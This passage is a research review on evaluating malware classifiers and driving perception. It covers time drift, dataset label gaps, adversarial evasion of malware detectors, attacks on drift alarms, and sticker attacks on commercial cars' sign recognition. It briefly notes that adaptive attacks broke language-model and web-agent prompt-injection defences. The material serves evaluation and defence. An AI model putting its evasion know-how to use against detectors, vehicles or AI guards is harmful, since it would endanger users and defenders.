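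Their second rule is that the harmless and malicious apps in each test period must date from the same time. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by spotting Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. Mismatched dates distorted Drebin's F1 score in both directions, raising it from 0.58 to 0.77 in the 2018 study and lowering it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the extended one.

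The last rule is that the share of malware in the test must be close to the share in practice. Kan and colleagues found estimates for Android between 6% and 16.3%, and chose 10%. The rule matters because precision depends on the base rate. They trained DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin, on data that was 90% malware. It scored 0.39 on later apps when 10% of them were malicious and 0.84 when 90% were, although its detection rate barely differed between the two tests.

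To summarise performance over time in one number, they define the area under time (AUT). Let P(k) be the score in month k and N the number of months. Then

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × the sum, for k = 1 to N − 1, of (P(k) + P(k + 1))/2.

The AUT formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. If a classifier scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 in four successive months, the pairs average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the AUT is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. The plain average of the four months is 0.65, which differs because the AUT gives the first and last months half the weight of the others. A classifier that scored a steady 0.63 would have the same AUT, so a steep decline can go unnoticed, and Kan and colleagues recommend calculating the AUT for shorter periods too.

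They trained both classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of the next four years.

| F1 score | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random splits of all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AUT, 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| AUT, 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUT, 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| AUT, 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| AUT, all four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In the last three months of 2018, the AUT was 0.14 for Drebin and 0.13 for DeepDrebin. DeepDrebin's F1 score for the whole test period was 0.36, 48 points lower than on random splits, and Kan and colleagues report drops of up to 50%. Most of the errors were missed malware. Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 3,201 harmless ones.

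Kan and colleagues tried to compensate by raising the share of malware in the training data. With 55% malware, Drebin's misses fell to 10,409, but its false alarms rose to 12,053 and its AUT only reached 0.51. The neural network had no advantage over the older methods across the four years of the longer test, although it did better in the second year. This overturned a 2018 finding that it seemed to age better than they did.

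Antivirus products are updated far more often than once every four years, so the later rows exaggerate the problem for a maintained product. The first few months are a fairer guide, and the drop there is smaller but still real. Drebin scored 0.75 over the first three months, compared with 0.85 on random splits. Kan and colleagues also found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. There is still a strong case for splitting by date, because it takes almost no extra work and a random split gives a classifier information about the future that no real detector has.

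### Ten common pitfalls

Errors like these are common even in good research. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences over ten years. They looked for ten pitfalls:

- data that doesn't represent the real problem (sampling bias)
- inaccurate labels
- training with information that would not be available in practice (data snooping)
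- patterns in the data that separate the classes but have nothing to do with security (spurious correlations)
- settings tuned on the test set
- missing or weak comparisons with other methods
- unsuitable performance measures
- neglect of the base rate
- evaluation only in the laboratory
- no proper account of attacks on the model itself

Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. More than half gave an inadequate account of attackers. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found in them.

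Two reviewers read each paper, and a third settled disputes. The reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt, and their initial agreement was high. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random, so the percentages describe these 30 papers better than they describe the field. The 30 include their own paper, Drebin. They also wrote to the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. All 49 accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall, but on average they agreed with only 63% of the findings.

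Because a pitfall may do little harm, Arp and colleagues ran experiments to measure the effects of several. One experiment examined the origins of apps in a dataset. About 80% of AndroZoo's apps come from Google Play, but an app with at least ten detections has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese app market. A researcher who ignores origin when sampling will therefore get mostly Google Play apps as harmless examples and mostly Chinese-market apps as malicious ones.

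Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets to one dataset and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. A classifier using the features of Drebin, a malware detector, detected 96.4% of the malware in the first dataset and 84.6% in the second, so it missed about four times as many malicious apps. With the features of another detector, Opseqs, the detection rate fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. Accuracy in the Drebin test fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one in both datasets.

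The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless. The classifier had partly learned to recognise which app store an app came from. This may not explain the whole difference, since malware that gets past Google's checks could also be harder to detect. The address is still convincing evidence that the classifier used a shortcut, which would improve its score on an ordinary test set drawn from the same mixture of stores.

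### Whether to keep uncertain cases

Arp and colleagues state that testers must not remove examples with uncertain labels from the test data. A detector in use will have to classify such files, so a test without them does not represent the real problem. Removing them also relies on later antivirus verdicts, which the detector will not have when it classifies a new file.

TESSERACT breaks this rule. Kan and colleagues excluded apps with one to three detections, which make up about 9% of AndroZoo, and Pendlebury and colleagues had excluded about 13% for the same reason. They argue that some classifiers' features were designed for a different labelling threshold, and that counting the ambiguous apps as either harmless or malicious would disadvantage those classifiers. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and Lorenzo Cavallaro co-wrote both the TESSERACT papers and the review, and Arp co-wrote the extended TESSERACT.

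Whether a test should leave out apps with ambiguous labels depends on its purpose. TESSERACT compares classifiers and measures how they age, so leaving out apps whose labels nobody trusts is defensible. But Arp and colleagues are right that its scores should not be read as estimates of performance on every app a phone might install. If a classifier errs on 2% of the clear cases and 9% of all apps are ambiguous, its error rate on all apps could be anywhere from 1.8% to 10.8%, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones it gets right. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting 2%.

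Arp and colleagues recommend waiting for the antivirus verdicts to settle, which would shrink the range. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work which found that detections become stable after about a year. But a quarter or more of malware families are new each month, so a year-old test set contains little of what a detector faces today. EMBER2024's wait of at least 30 days before confirming a file as harmless is a compromise between unsettled labels and outdated samples.

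### What people can label in a road scene

Driving datasets avoid some of these difficulties because a person can usually see whether a picture contains a pedestrian, but their labels can still leave out hidden hazards. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) told annotators to mark an object only if they could recognise it in that frame and less than 90% of it was hidden. Under such a rule, a child completely hidden behind a parked van gets no label, although a careful driver would slow down in case a child was there.

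Labels for decisions are less certain than labels for objects. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, to draft explanations of why a car acted as it did and assessments of how risky the alternatives would have been. Before making corrections, human experts agreed with 84.69% of the explanations and 76.11% of the risk assessments. Huang and colleagues stress that the risk labels are judgements about actions nobody took. Salako and Muhammad's braking monitor raised the same difficulty, because there is no recording of a crash that would have happened but did not.

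A more serious limit is that annotators must name each object from a fixed list. If "horse" isn't on the list, annotators will not box horses, so a perception system that ignores every horse is not penalised, and one that reports a horse may even be penalised for a false detection. Embacher and colleagues show how much such lists leave out. They searched eleven public driving datasets for 90 categories of unusual objects and scenes, and found many of them in datasets with very short lists.

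| Dataset | Images searched | Classes on the original list | SearchAD categories found (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 14,999 | 8 | 47 |
| EuroCity Persons | 47,335 | 8 | 76 |
| BDD100K | 100,000 | 12 | 80 |
| Cityscapes | 24,998 | 30 | 75 |
| nuScenes | 80,314 | 32 | 56 |

The last column covers only the training and validation images because the test labels are secret. Some of the original lists also include several entries for background, such as sky and road. The images already contained the rare objects, but the labels could not be used to score a system on them.

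A fixed list of categories can also force a wrong label. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) describes a system that searches driving images with vision-language models and records what it finds in set categories. The system correctly described one road user as being in a wheelchair, but it had no wheelchair category, so the final record said "cyclist in lane". A later search of the records for wheelchairs would not have found this one.

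### Errors in driving labels

Generating categories automatically can also produce duplicates. Embacher and colleagues criticise OpenAD, a dataset with 206 automatically generated classes, because it lists "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone" separately. A system could find every cone and still get many of the names wrong.

Other labels are correct for a whole recording but wrong for individual frames. nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset, includes descriptions of 20-second scenes. Guillen-Perez compared a keyword search of these descriptions with 108 hand-checked frames and found that only 41% of the hazards reported by the search were in the frame. If the car passes roadworks during a scene, every frame in that scene gets the tag "construction", even those in which no roadworks are visible.

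These findings do not measure the share of wrong boxes in a finished dataset. SearchAD gives some idea of the error rate a careful project will tolerate, since Embacher and colleagues required their annotation company to get more than 98% of labels right in every batch. An error rate of 2% would mean about 10,000 wrong boxes among the 513,265 that SearchAD published.

They checked a random tenth of the images in each batch. If a rare category appears in 50 images, that sample will contain about five of them, too few to show how often the annotators overlooked it. For such categories, it matters that the company's own experts also checked every frame. Each image received at least two reviews.

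### Searching for rare objects by hand

SearchAD, which appeared in April 2026, is valuable mainly because people looked at all of its 423,798 images. The work took eight months and, at more than a minute per image, must have required over 7,000 hours. The categories include wheelchairs, people with crutches, carriages, fog and temporarily invalidated road signs. The annotators also had to distinguish real horses from horse statues.

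Some of the 90 categories, such as traffic cones and rubbish bins, are not especially rare. But each of the 30 rarest appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. Even a dataset of this size allows only rough estimates of a system's performance on the rarest categories. If a system misses 5 of 50 examples, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%.

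Datasets built from pre-selected scenes offer more examples for less work, but they distort the frequencies. Embacher and colleagues compared their dataset, SearchAD, with CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes chosen from three larger datasets. CODA's categories are about ten times rarer than the ordinary classes in BDD100K, and many of SearchAD's are another ten times rarer than CODA's. A tester who knows the true frequencies can correct for the distortion. Scenes that the selection missed are a worse problem, because recovering them requires searching the discarded images.

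SearchAD's list of 90 categories is longer and more carefully chosen, but it is still fixed, and it does not include a mattress on the road. The dataset also lacks any event that the cameras used for its eleven source datasets never recorded. Synthetic driving data can add such events, but only if someone thinks to include them.

### When a model chooses the hard cases

Few companies can have people look at every image, so developers increasingly use vision-language models to pick out unusual driving. Huang and colleagues did this for nuReasoning, a set of 20,000 clips from the logs of the automated-vehicle developer Motional. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the front-camera video of more than 100,000 candidate clips from 1 to 10 for difficulty. Human experts then reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as valid long-tail scenarios.

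That percentage shows that the model's choices were mostly good, but it doesn't measure how many unusual clips the model scored below 5, because the experts never saw those. If the 20,000 clips in the dataset are all that the experts confirmed, they looked at about 24,500, and more than 75,000 went unexamined. If just 2% of the unexamined clips were hard cases that the model had missed, the dataset would lack more than 1,500 of them. Reviewing a random sample of the rejected clips would give a direct estimate of how many are missing.

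The scoring rule favours hazards that the car or its driver handled. Gemini was instructed to give high scores only when something unusual made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lane. This sensibly excludes a cow in a distant field, but a clip of a car that fails to detect a hazard and drives on as normal would probably score low too, unless Gemini detected that the safety margin had shrunk. Waymo's search for difficult scenes had a similar weakness, because its rules relied on labels from Waymo's own detection software.

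Guillen-Perez tested several selectors on the same 108 frames. CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, found 47.5% of the relevant features, while a newer vision-language model found 81.4%. The newer model found 93.2% when given a list of objects from a separate detector, and a panel of models with a "judge" found 96.6%. The panel did worst on debris in the road, finding only 75%. These results come from one independent researcher and a small set of frames chosen to be challenging. The panel's overall figure is hard to reconcile with the breakdown by category, in which only one of five categories reaches 96.6%. Guillen-Perez acknowledges that if the detector misses an object, the models that rely on its list may miss it too.

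SearchAD is a much harder test. Embacher and colleagues had eight models rank the test images by how well they matched a description of each category. For a category with 50 relevant images, for example, they counted how many of those were in the model's top 50. The best model averaged 17.9% across all categories. It scored 14.27% on mean average precision, a stricter measure that they prefer, which takes account of the whole ranking. It was weakest on unusual signs, at 4.12%. Typical mistakes included returning ambulances in a search for medical staff and mistaking a dirty windscreen for fog. Training one of the weaker models on SearchAD's own examples raised its score from 9.14% to 12.06%.

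These figures make it very likely that a long-tail dataset chosen by a model lacks some of the cases the model recognises poorly. They don't transfer directly to nuReasoning, because none of the eight models is Gemini and ranking nearly 80,000 still images is a different task from scoring a video clip. Human review of the selected clips removes false finds but cannot restore missed ones. Huang and colleagues themselves warn that biases of the model and its categories can remain after human checking.

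The blind spots of a model used to build a dataset matter most when the same kind of model is later tested on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the clips for nuReasoning and drafted many of the labels, and Huang and colleagues also evaluate it on the dataset. Any scene that it failed to recognise as unusual was unlikely to enter the test, so its score probably understates how often it misreads unusual scenes on the road.

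## Attack experiments on malware classifiers

In an attack experiment, a researcher takes malicious files that a classifier detects, alters them, and counts how many the classifier then misses. The altered files are new, whereas a dataset audit can only examine files already collected.

### Altering a file and altering its features

An altered malware file is a successful attack only if the classifier labels it harmless and it still runs and does what the original did. Programs are much harder to alter without breaking them than images are. A photograph still shows the same thing after slight changes to its pixels, but changing a single byte can stop a program from running.

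Many researchers have avoided this difficulty by editing the features, the list of numbers that the classifier receives, instead of the program itself. This is called a feature-space attack. In a problem-space attack, the researcher edits the program and lets the classifier extract the features in the normal way.

Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues analysed how programs relate to their features in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). A program determines its features, but there is no general way to work backwards from a list of features to a program, and some lists match no program. An addition to a real program that changes one feature will also usually change others, such as the file's size. Of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years, only about 40 dealt with malware, and many of those worked only with features.

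Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, checked altered feature lists for a Windows malware classifier against simple consistency rules. For example, a file cannot import more named functions than its total number of imports. None of the lists produced by a standard attack from image research passed the check. A file-level attack produced working programs because it tested each one in a sandbox, but it took about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for the standard attack.

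Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether the easier attack, which alters feature lists instead of files, was still useful for training. They retrained the classifier on altered examples and then tested it with the file-level attack. The original classifier caught 76.25% of the altered files. Training on altered feature lists raised this only to 76.83%, and using four times as many lists made no difference. Training on altered files raised it to 95.24%. The two attacks had changed different features, and by very different amounts. In a parallel experiment on network traffic from hijacked computers, where both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, training on altered feature lists worked as well as training on realistic examples.

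The 95.24% figure is probably optimistic, because the training and test files came from the same attack. An Android study, *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), found that training on one type of file-level attack does not always protect against another.

In 2025, ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* tested detectors in separate tracks for feature-level attacks, file-level attacks and drift. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the system that won the feature-level track and reports these results for apps from 2020 to 2022. The attack columns give the detection rate when the attacker could change up to 100 features.

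| Detector | No attack | Feature-level attack | File-level attack | AUT (drift) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.78 |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.77 |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.62 |
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.79 |

Drebin's performance held up best over time of all the detectors, yet it detected no malware under the strongest feature-level attack. C-PCT did almost as badly under that attack but much better than SecSVM and Drebin under the file-level attack. The two attacks also gave the attacker different knowledge and access. The feature-level attacker knew which features the detectors used and could query them without limit, while the file-level attacker knew neither the model nor its features. DeepTrust's designers produced its file-level figure themselves, in a test outside the competition.

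### Thirty Windows detectors compared

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 Windows malware detectors under the same conditions. One consists of decision trees that use an earlier version of EMBER2024's hand-designed features. Five are neural networks, four of which read a file's raw bytes and one of which treats the file as a greyscale image. The other 24 are certifiable variants of the four byte-reading networks. They take a vote over many partial or randomly altered copies of a file, which lets their designers prove limits on the effect of small changes.

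All the models were trained on the same files, which dated from 2017 or earlier. A random tenth of about 750,000 files served as the test set. Ponte and colleagues set each detection threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, except in the certifiable models, where changing the threshold could have interfered with the proofs. The test-set score is the F1 score.

For the temporal score, they took files from a collection assembled in 2022 and sorted them into ten periods between January 2019 and April 2022. Let |Sᵢ| be the number of files in period i, |D| the number in all periods together, and F1ᵢ the model's F1 score in period i. Then

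T = the sum, over all periods i, of (|Sᵢ| / |D|) × F1ᵢ.

T is an average that weights each period by its number of files. Ponte and colleagues chose it because the area under time, the measure used in TESSERACT, does not depend on those numbers. If a model scores 0 on a period with two files and 0.8 on a period with a hundred, the area is 0.4 and the weighted average is 0.78. A drawback of the weighting is that T depends heavily on how a model did in early 2022, because the last of the ten periods contains 43% of the files.

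For the robustness score, they altered 5,000 programs from the test set with three published types of file-level attack. These attacks overwrite or add content without affecting what the program does, and the amount ranges from very little to several megabytes. An attack could query the model up to 500 times and use the answers to choose its next alteration. Let DR(ε) be the share of altered files that the model still detects when the attacker may change up to ε bytes, and let ε_max be the largest change in the whole experiment. Then

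R = (1/ε_max) × the area under the curve DR(ε) from ε = 0 to ε = ε_max.

R is the detection rate averaged over all sizes of change, so a model that detected everything would score 1. Because the scale is in bytes, the largest changes dominate the score. If ε_max were 5 megabytes, changes smaller than 50 kilobytes would account for only 1% of the score.

A fourth score measures speed on an ordinary processor as e^(−t), where t is the average time per file in seconds. The overall score is the plain average of the four. These are the results for six of the models.

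| Model | Test set | Over time | Under attack | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (hand-designed features) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDNN (reads 100 KB) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv (reads 2 MB) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv (reads 500 KB) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 (file as picture) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
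| BBDNN-RsDel (certifiable) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The decision trees and MalConv both score 0.99 on the test set, so a buyer with only that figure would have no reason to prefer either. Over time, the trees score 0.78 and MalConv 0.52. The gap widens under attack, where the trees score 0.80 and MalConv 0.18. Nine of the 30 models scored 0.96 or more on the test set, but their robustness scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.80.

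Ponte and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features still work better for Windows malware than features a network learns from raw bytes. That may be right, but the benchmark includes only one feature-based model, and BBDNN, a raw-byte network, was almost as robust. They suggest that BBDNN may be robust because its input window is small, so much of the content the attacks added fell outside the part of the file it reads. If so, it might do worse against other attacks.

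The overall ranking is less informative than the separate scores. When Ponte and colleagues left out speed, BBDNN-RsDel rose from 22nd place to 4th. A company that scans files on large servers would care much less about speed than one whose product runs on old laptops.

The temporal score is the least well supported. Ponte and colleagues dated each file by a timestamp inside it, which a malware author can falsify. They discarded implausible dates and looked for better ones on VirusTotal, but only a third of the files were there. Of those, 45% were first submitted after the collection was supposedly complete. The scores of the six best models also fluctuated between periods instead of falling steadily. Since the later files came from a different collection, some of the drop from 0.99 to 0.78 may reflect the change of source rather than the passage of time.

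The robustness score depends on a fixed set of three attack types. Attacking the certifiable models directly would have taken too much computing time, so Ponte and colleagues tested these models on files they had altered to fool other models. This should have favoured the certifiable models, yet 18 of the 24 scored below 0.2. The benchmark also omits models trained on altered files, again because of the computing time required.

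### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in EXE-Bench responded to each model's answers, but nobody redesigned them to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. A defence can pass such a test merely because the attack does not suit it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and adjusts the attack to it. The principle that a defence must withstand such an attacker comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows the method.

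Studies differ in how much an adaptive attacker knows. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which is about AI programs that browse the web, the attacker knows the defence's inputs and decision rules but cannot inspect the numbers inside the model. In other studies, the attacker has full access.

Researchers learned the importance of adaptive testing from a long series of failed defences for image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the early cases. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that adaptive attackers could evade all ten of the detection methods they tested. Anish Athalye and colleagues then found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obscured gradients. A gradient shows which small changes to the input will most affect the model's score. Obscuring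 it defeats standard attacks that rely on it, but the inputs that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can look for them another way.

Carlini and others published a checklist for testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Several items check whether the attack itself is working. For instance, an attack that improves its input over many steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step, and an adaptive attack should do better than any other. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applied the checklist to Sabre, a published defence whose designers had run no adaptive attack. In their tests, Sabre had seemed more accurate against a hundred-step attack than against a one-step attack, and they should have taken this as a sign that something was wrong. Correcting one line of code broke the defence.

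Designers who try to test a defence adaptively can still miss its weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although the designers had attempted adaptive tests. For each one, they read the paper, worked out why the defence might still be vulnerable, and built an attack around that hypothesis. They claim only that a convincing case for a defence needs a stronger test, not that the underlying ideas are worthless. Adaptive attacks have since defeated language-model defences too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking twelve well-known defences wholly or substantially, and *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a guard that almost completely stopped a fixed attack but failed about one time in three once the attacker adapted.

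DeepTrust's results look less certain in this light. The system passes each app through a sequence of different networks, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute its strength partly to the attacker's inability to tell which network gave the answer. The competition's attacker had only limited knowledge of DeepTrust's design. DeepTrust did outperform its rivals under the competition's attacks, but because it benefits from secrecy, it particularly needs testing by an attacker who knows how it works.

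### Attack and drift together

EXE-Bench measured drift on unaltered newer files and robustness on altered older ones, but a detector in use must handle newer files that attackers may also have altered. Drift and evasion are also hard to separate because malware authors keep changing their programs to avoid detection. *REPLICANT* (2026) points out that drift in malware is therefore partly evasion.

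Researchers at Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida studied attacks combined with concept drift in *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026). They trained seven types of classifier on Android apps from a single year between 2008 and 2020, then attacked them by altering the feature values of apps from later years. Accuracy under attack tended to fall as the gap between the two years grew. The correlation between the gap and the loss of accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.76, depending on the features and on whether the apps had run on real phones or emulators.

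Part of this loss is ordinary drift, because the classifiers also became less accurate on unaltered apps. In several settings, however, accuracy fell faster under attack, especially for classifiers trained on data from the earliest years. Retraining on all the data accumulated so far recovered only some of the loss. The researchers suggest that old examples stabilise a classifier while weakening what it learns from recent ones.

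Some detectors receive regular updates to counter drift. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a Windows detector trained on older labelled files and 500 labelled files from the current month. They updated it each month from July to November 2024, tested it on the following month's malware, and tried two kinds of additional training.

| Training | Success of feature-level attack | Success of file-level attack | Unaltered malware detected |
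|---|---|---|---|
| Updates for drift only | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| With feature-level attacks added | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| With file-level attacks added | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Updating for drift gave no protection against the feature-level attack. Each kind of additional training helped against the attack it used but not against the other. Even against the attack used in training, the protection was limited. When Li and colleagues let the feature-level attacker make changes four times as large, its success rate against the detector in the second row rose from 3.2% to 75.9%.

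The 100% in the table describes changes to the numbers the detector receives, and nobody showed that working programs could produce them. The 12.9% is closer to what an attacker could do, although it varied a great deal from month to month. It is also not a general estimate of how dangerous the attack is, since the same attack succeeded over 90% of the time when Li and colleagues used it on MalConv. They think their own detector did better because it converts each file into an image and responds little to small local changes. But Ponte and colleagues found their image-based detector the easiest to fool with small changes, so the conversion alone cannot explain the result, and the training and the type of attack must matter too.

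The rates in the table also exclude malware that was harder to detect. To compare the detectors fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine detector versions had detected before alteration. This left between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the threshold, which were the files the detectors had classified as malware with the most confidence.

Another way to cope with drift is to use an alarm that flags files unlike those in the training data, so that an analyst can examine them. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked two such alarms together with a classifier. CADE measures how far a file is from the centre of each known class, and Transcendent estimates how typical a file is of the class the classifier assigned to it. In the main tests, the analyst could examine the 500 most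 unusual files in a month. An attack succeeded only if the classifier classified the malware as harmless and the alarm did not rank it among those 500.

Against the classifier alone, larger changes made the attack more successful. On Windows files, the success rate rose from about 78% with the smallest changes to between 96% and 100% with the largest. With CADE added, increasing the changes beyond a certain size made the attack less successful, because the altered files no longer resembled anything in the training data and CADE flagged them.

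Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used the classifier's own internal representation of a file than when it used a separately trained model. This fits the older finding that redundancy helps little when the components fail together. Yang and colleagues also tried poisoning, in which the attacker plants examples in the data used for retraining. With either alarm in place, planting more examples sometimes made the attack less successful.

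These results are encouraging for drift alarms, but they don't come from a full adaptive test. The attacks were at feature level, and each targeted a model of either the classifier or the alarm, not both. The assumed workload of 500 files is also heavy, at about 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of the Android apps.

### Successful and failed attacks

One altered file is enough to prove that a classifier has a weakness if the classifier detected the original but misses the altered version, and the altered version still does the same harm. A complete antivirus product might still stop the program by other means, such as monitoring its behaviour as it runs.

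A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the attack itself may be faulty. The study of Android apps from 2008 to 2020 included a second attack, whose average success rate rounded to zero in every setting. The researchers found that a step meant to keep the features valid had removed most or all of the attack's changes. For some of the features, the classifiers had received the original input. If the researchers had not investigated, the result would have looked like excellent robustness.

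Careful tests can also miss a weakness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example from research on attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. The designers of one defence had varied several settings of the attack but had never combined two particular changes, which together revealed a vulnerability. According to the 2019 checklist, there are probably completely ineffective defences that would satisfy all its recommendations.

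Attack experiments thus give only a lower bound on failures, as Goodfellow and Papernot said of testing in general. The decision trees' score of 0.80 in EXE-Bench might well fall if an attacker designed an attack for them or had more than 500 queries.

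## Physical attack experiments on driving perception

Unlike a malware classifier, which receives a file exactly as the attacker wrote it, a car's camera captures an altered road sign from a changing distance and angle, in whatever light there is, and usually for several seconds. Even if the perception model makes a mistake, the rest of the vehicle may correct it or not act on it. A successful physical attack therefore has to fool the model through a real sensor and then change what the car does, but many published experiments tested only the first step.

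### Signs, lanes and lidar

The first researchers to study physical attacks on driving perception disagreed about whether they were dangerous. According to the survey *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a 2017 paper claimed that adversarial examples were no cause for concern in automated vehicles' object detection. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues made research models miss a stop sign by putting printed stickers on it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

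*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) summarises several experiments by other teams on lane-keeping and lidar. In one, road patches that looked like dirt made an automated lane-centring system steer out of its lane. In another, small painted marks led a car towards the opposite lane.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) studied laser pulses that make a lidar detect objects that are not there. Later attacks hid real objects. One team 3D-printed a traffic cone that neither the camera nor the lidar detected.

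### Four commercial cars

Most of these attacks targeted research models, which may have little in common with the software in commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues carried out the first large comparison on commercial vehicles in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading US brands, which they call C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, giving five functions to test.

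Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from detectors: Eykholt's, known as RP2, and two later ones called SIB and FTE. Each had already fooled research models other than the one used to develop it. None had public code, so the team reproduced them and made two versions of each using two publicly available detectors. Testing the six versions against five functions gave 30 combinations.

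Each car passed each altered sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Success originally reported on unfamiliar models | Versions that worked on C2's stop-sign function | Combinations that worked on the other four functions |
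|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run, and the other two worked in every run. The overall attack success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The original rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE had the highest original rate and had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four of these cars.

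C2's speed-limit function resisted all the attacks, but its stop-sign function was more vulnerable to two of them than research models had been. Wang and colleagues could not establish why, though they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the stop-sign function to avoid false alarms or may still be using an older model design. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

The 6.67% and 51.6% figures are only roughly comparable, because the older papers mostly counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign, while the new study counted journeys past a sign. The new study also made only three runs per combination. By the calculation behind the rule of three, three failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 63% for that combination. Wang and colleagues think further runs would probably have given the same results, since the runs within each combination all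 had the same outcome. Together, the 84 failed runs are much stronger evidence, although runs with the same car and sign on the same afternoon are not independent.

They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, but for four of those brands they tested only one model. The estimate would be right only if each brand used much the same system in all its cars.

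### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the low success rate is that many cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 still behaved as if the sign were there, and discarded it only after passing its position. Ordinary object tracking, which carries a detection from one video frame to the next, typically lasts less than three seconds.

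If a car has this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, because one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. An attacker who wants to fake a sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are m such moments, and that the attack succeeds at moment i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. Then

success of hiding = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

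success of faking = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ).

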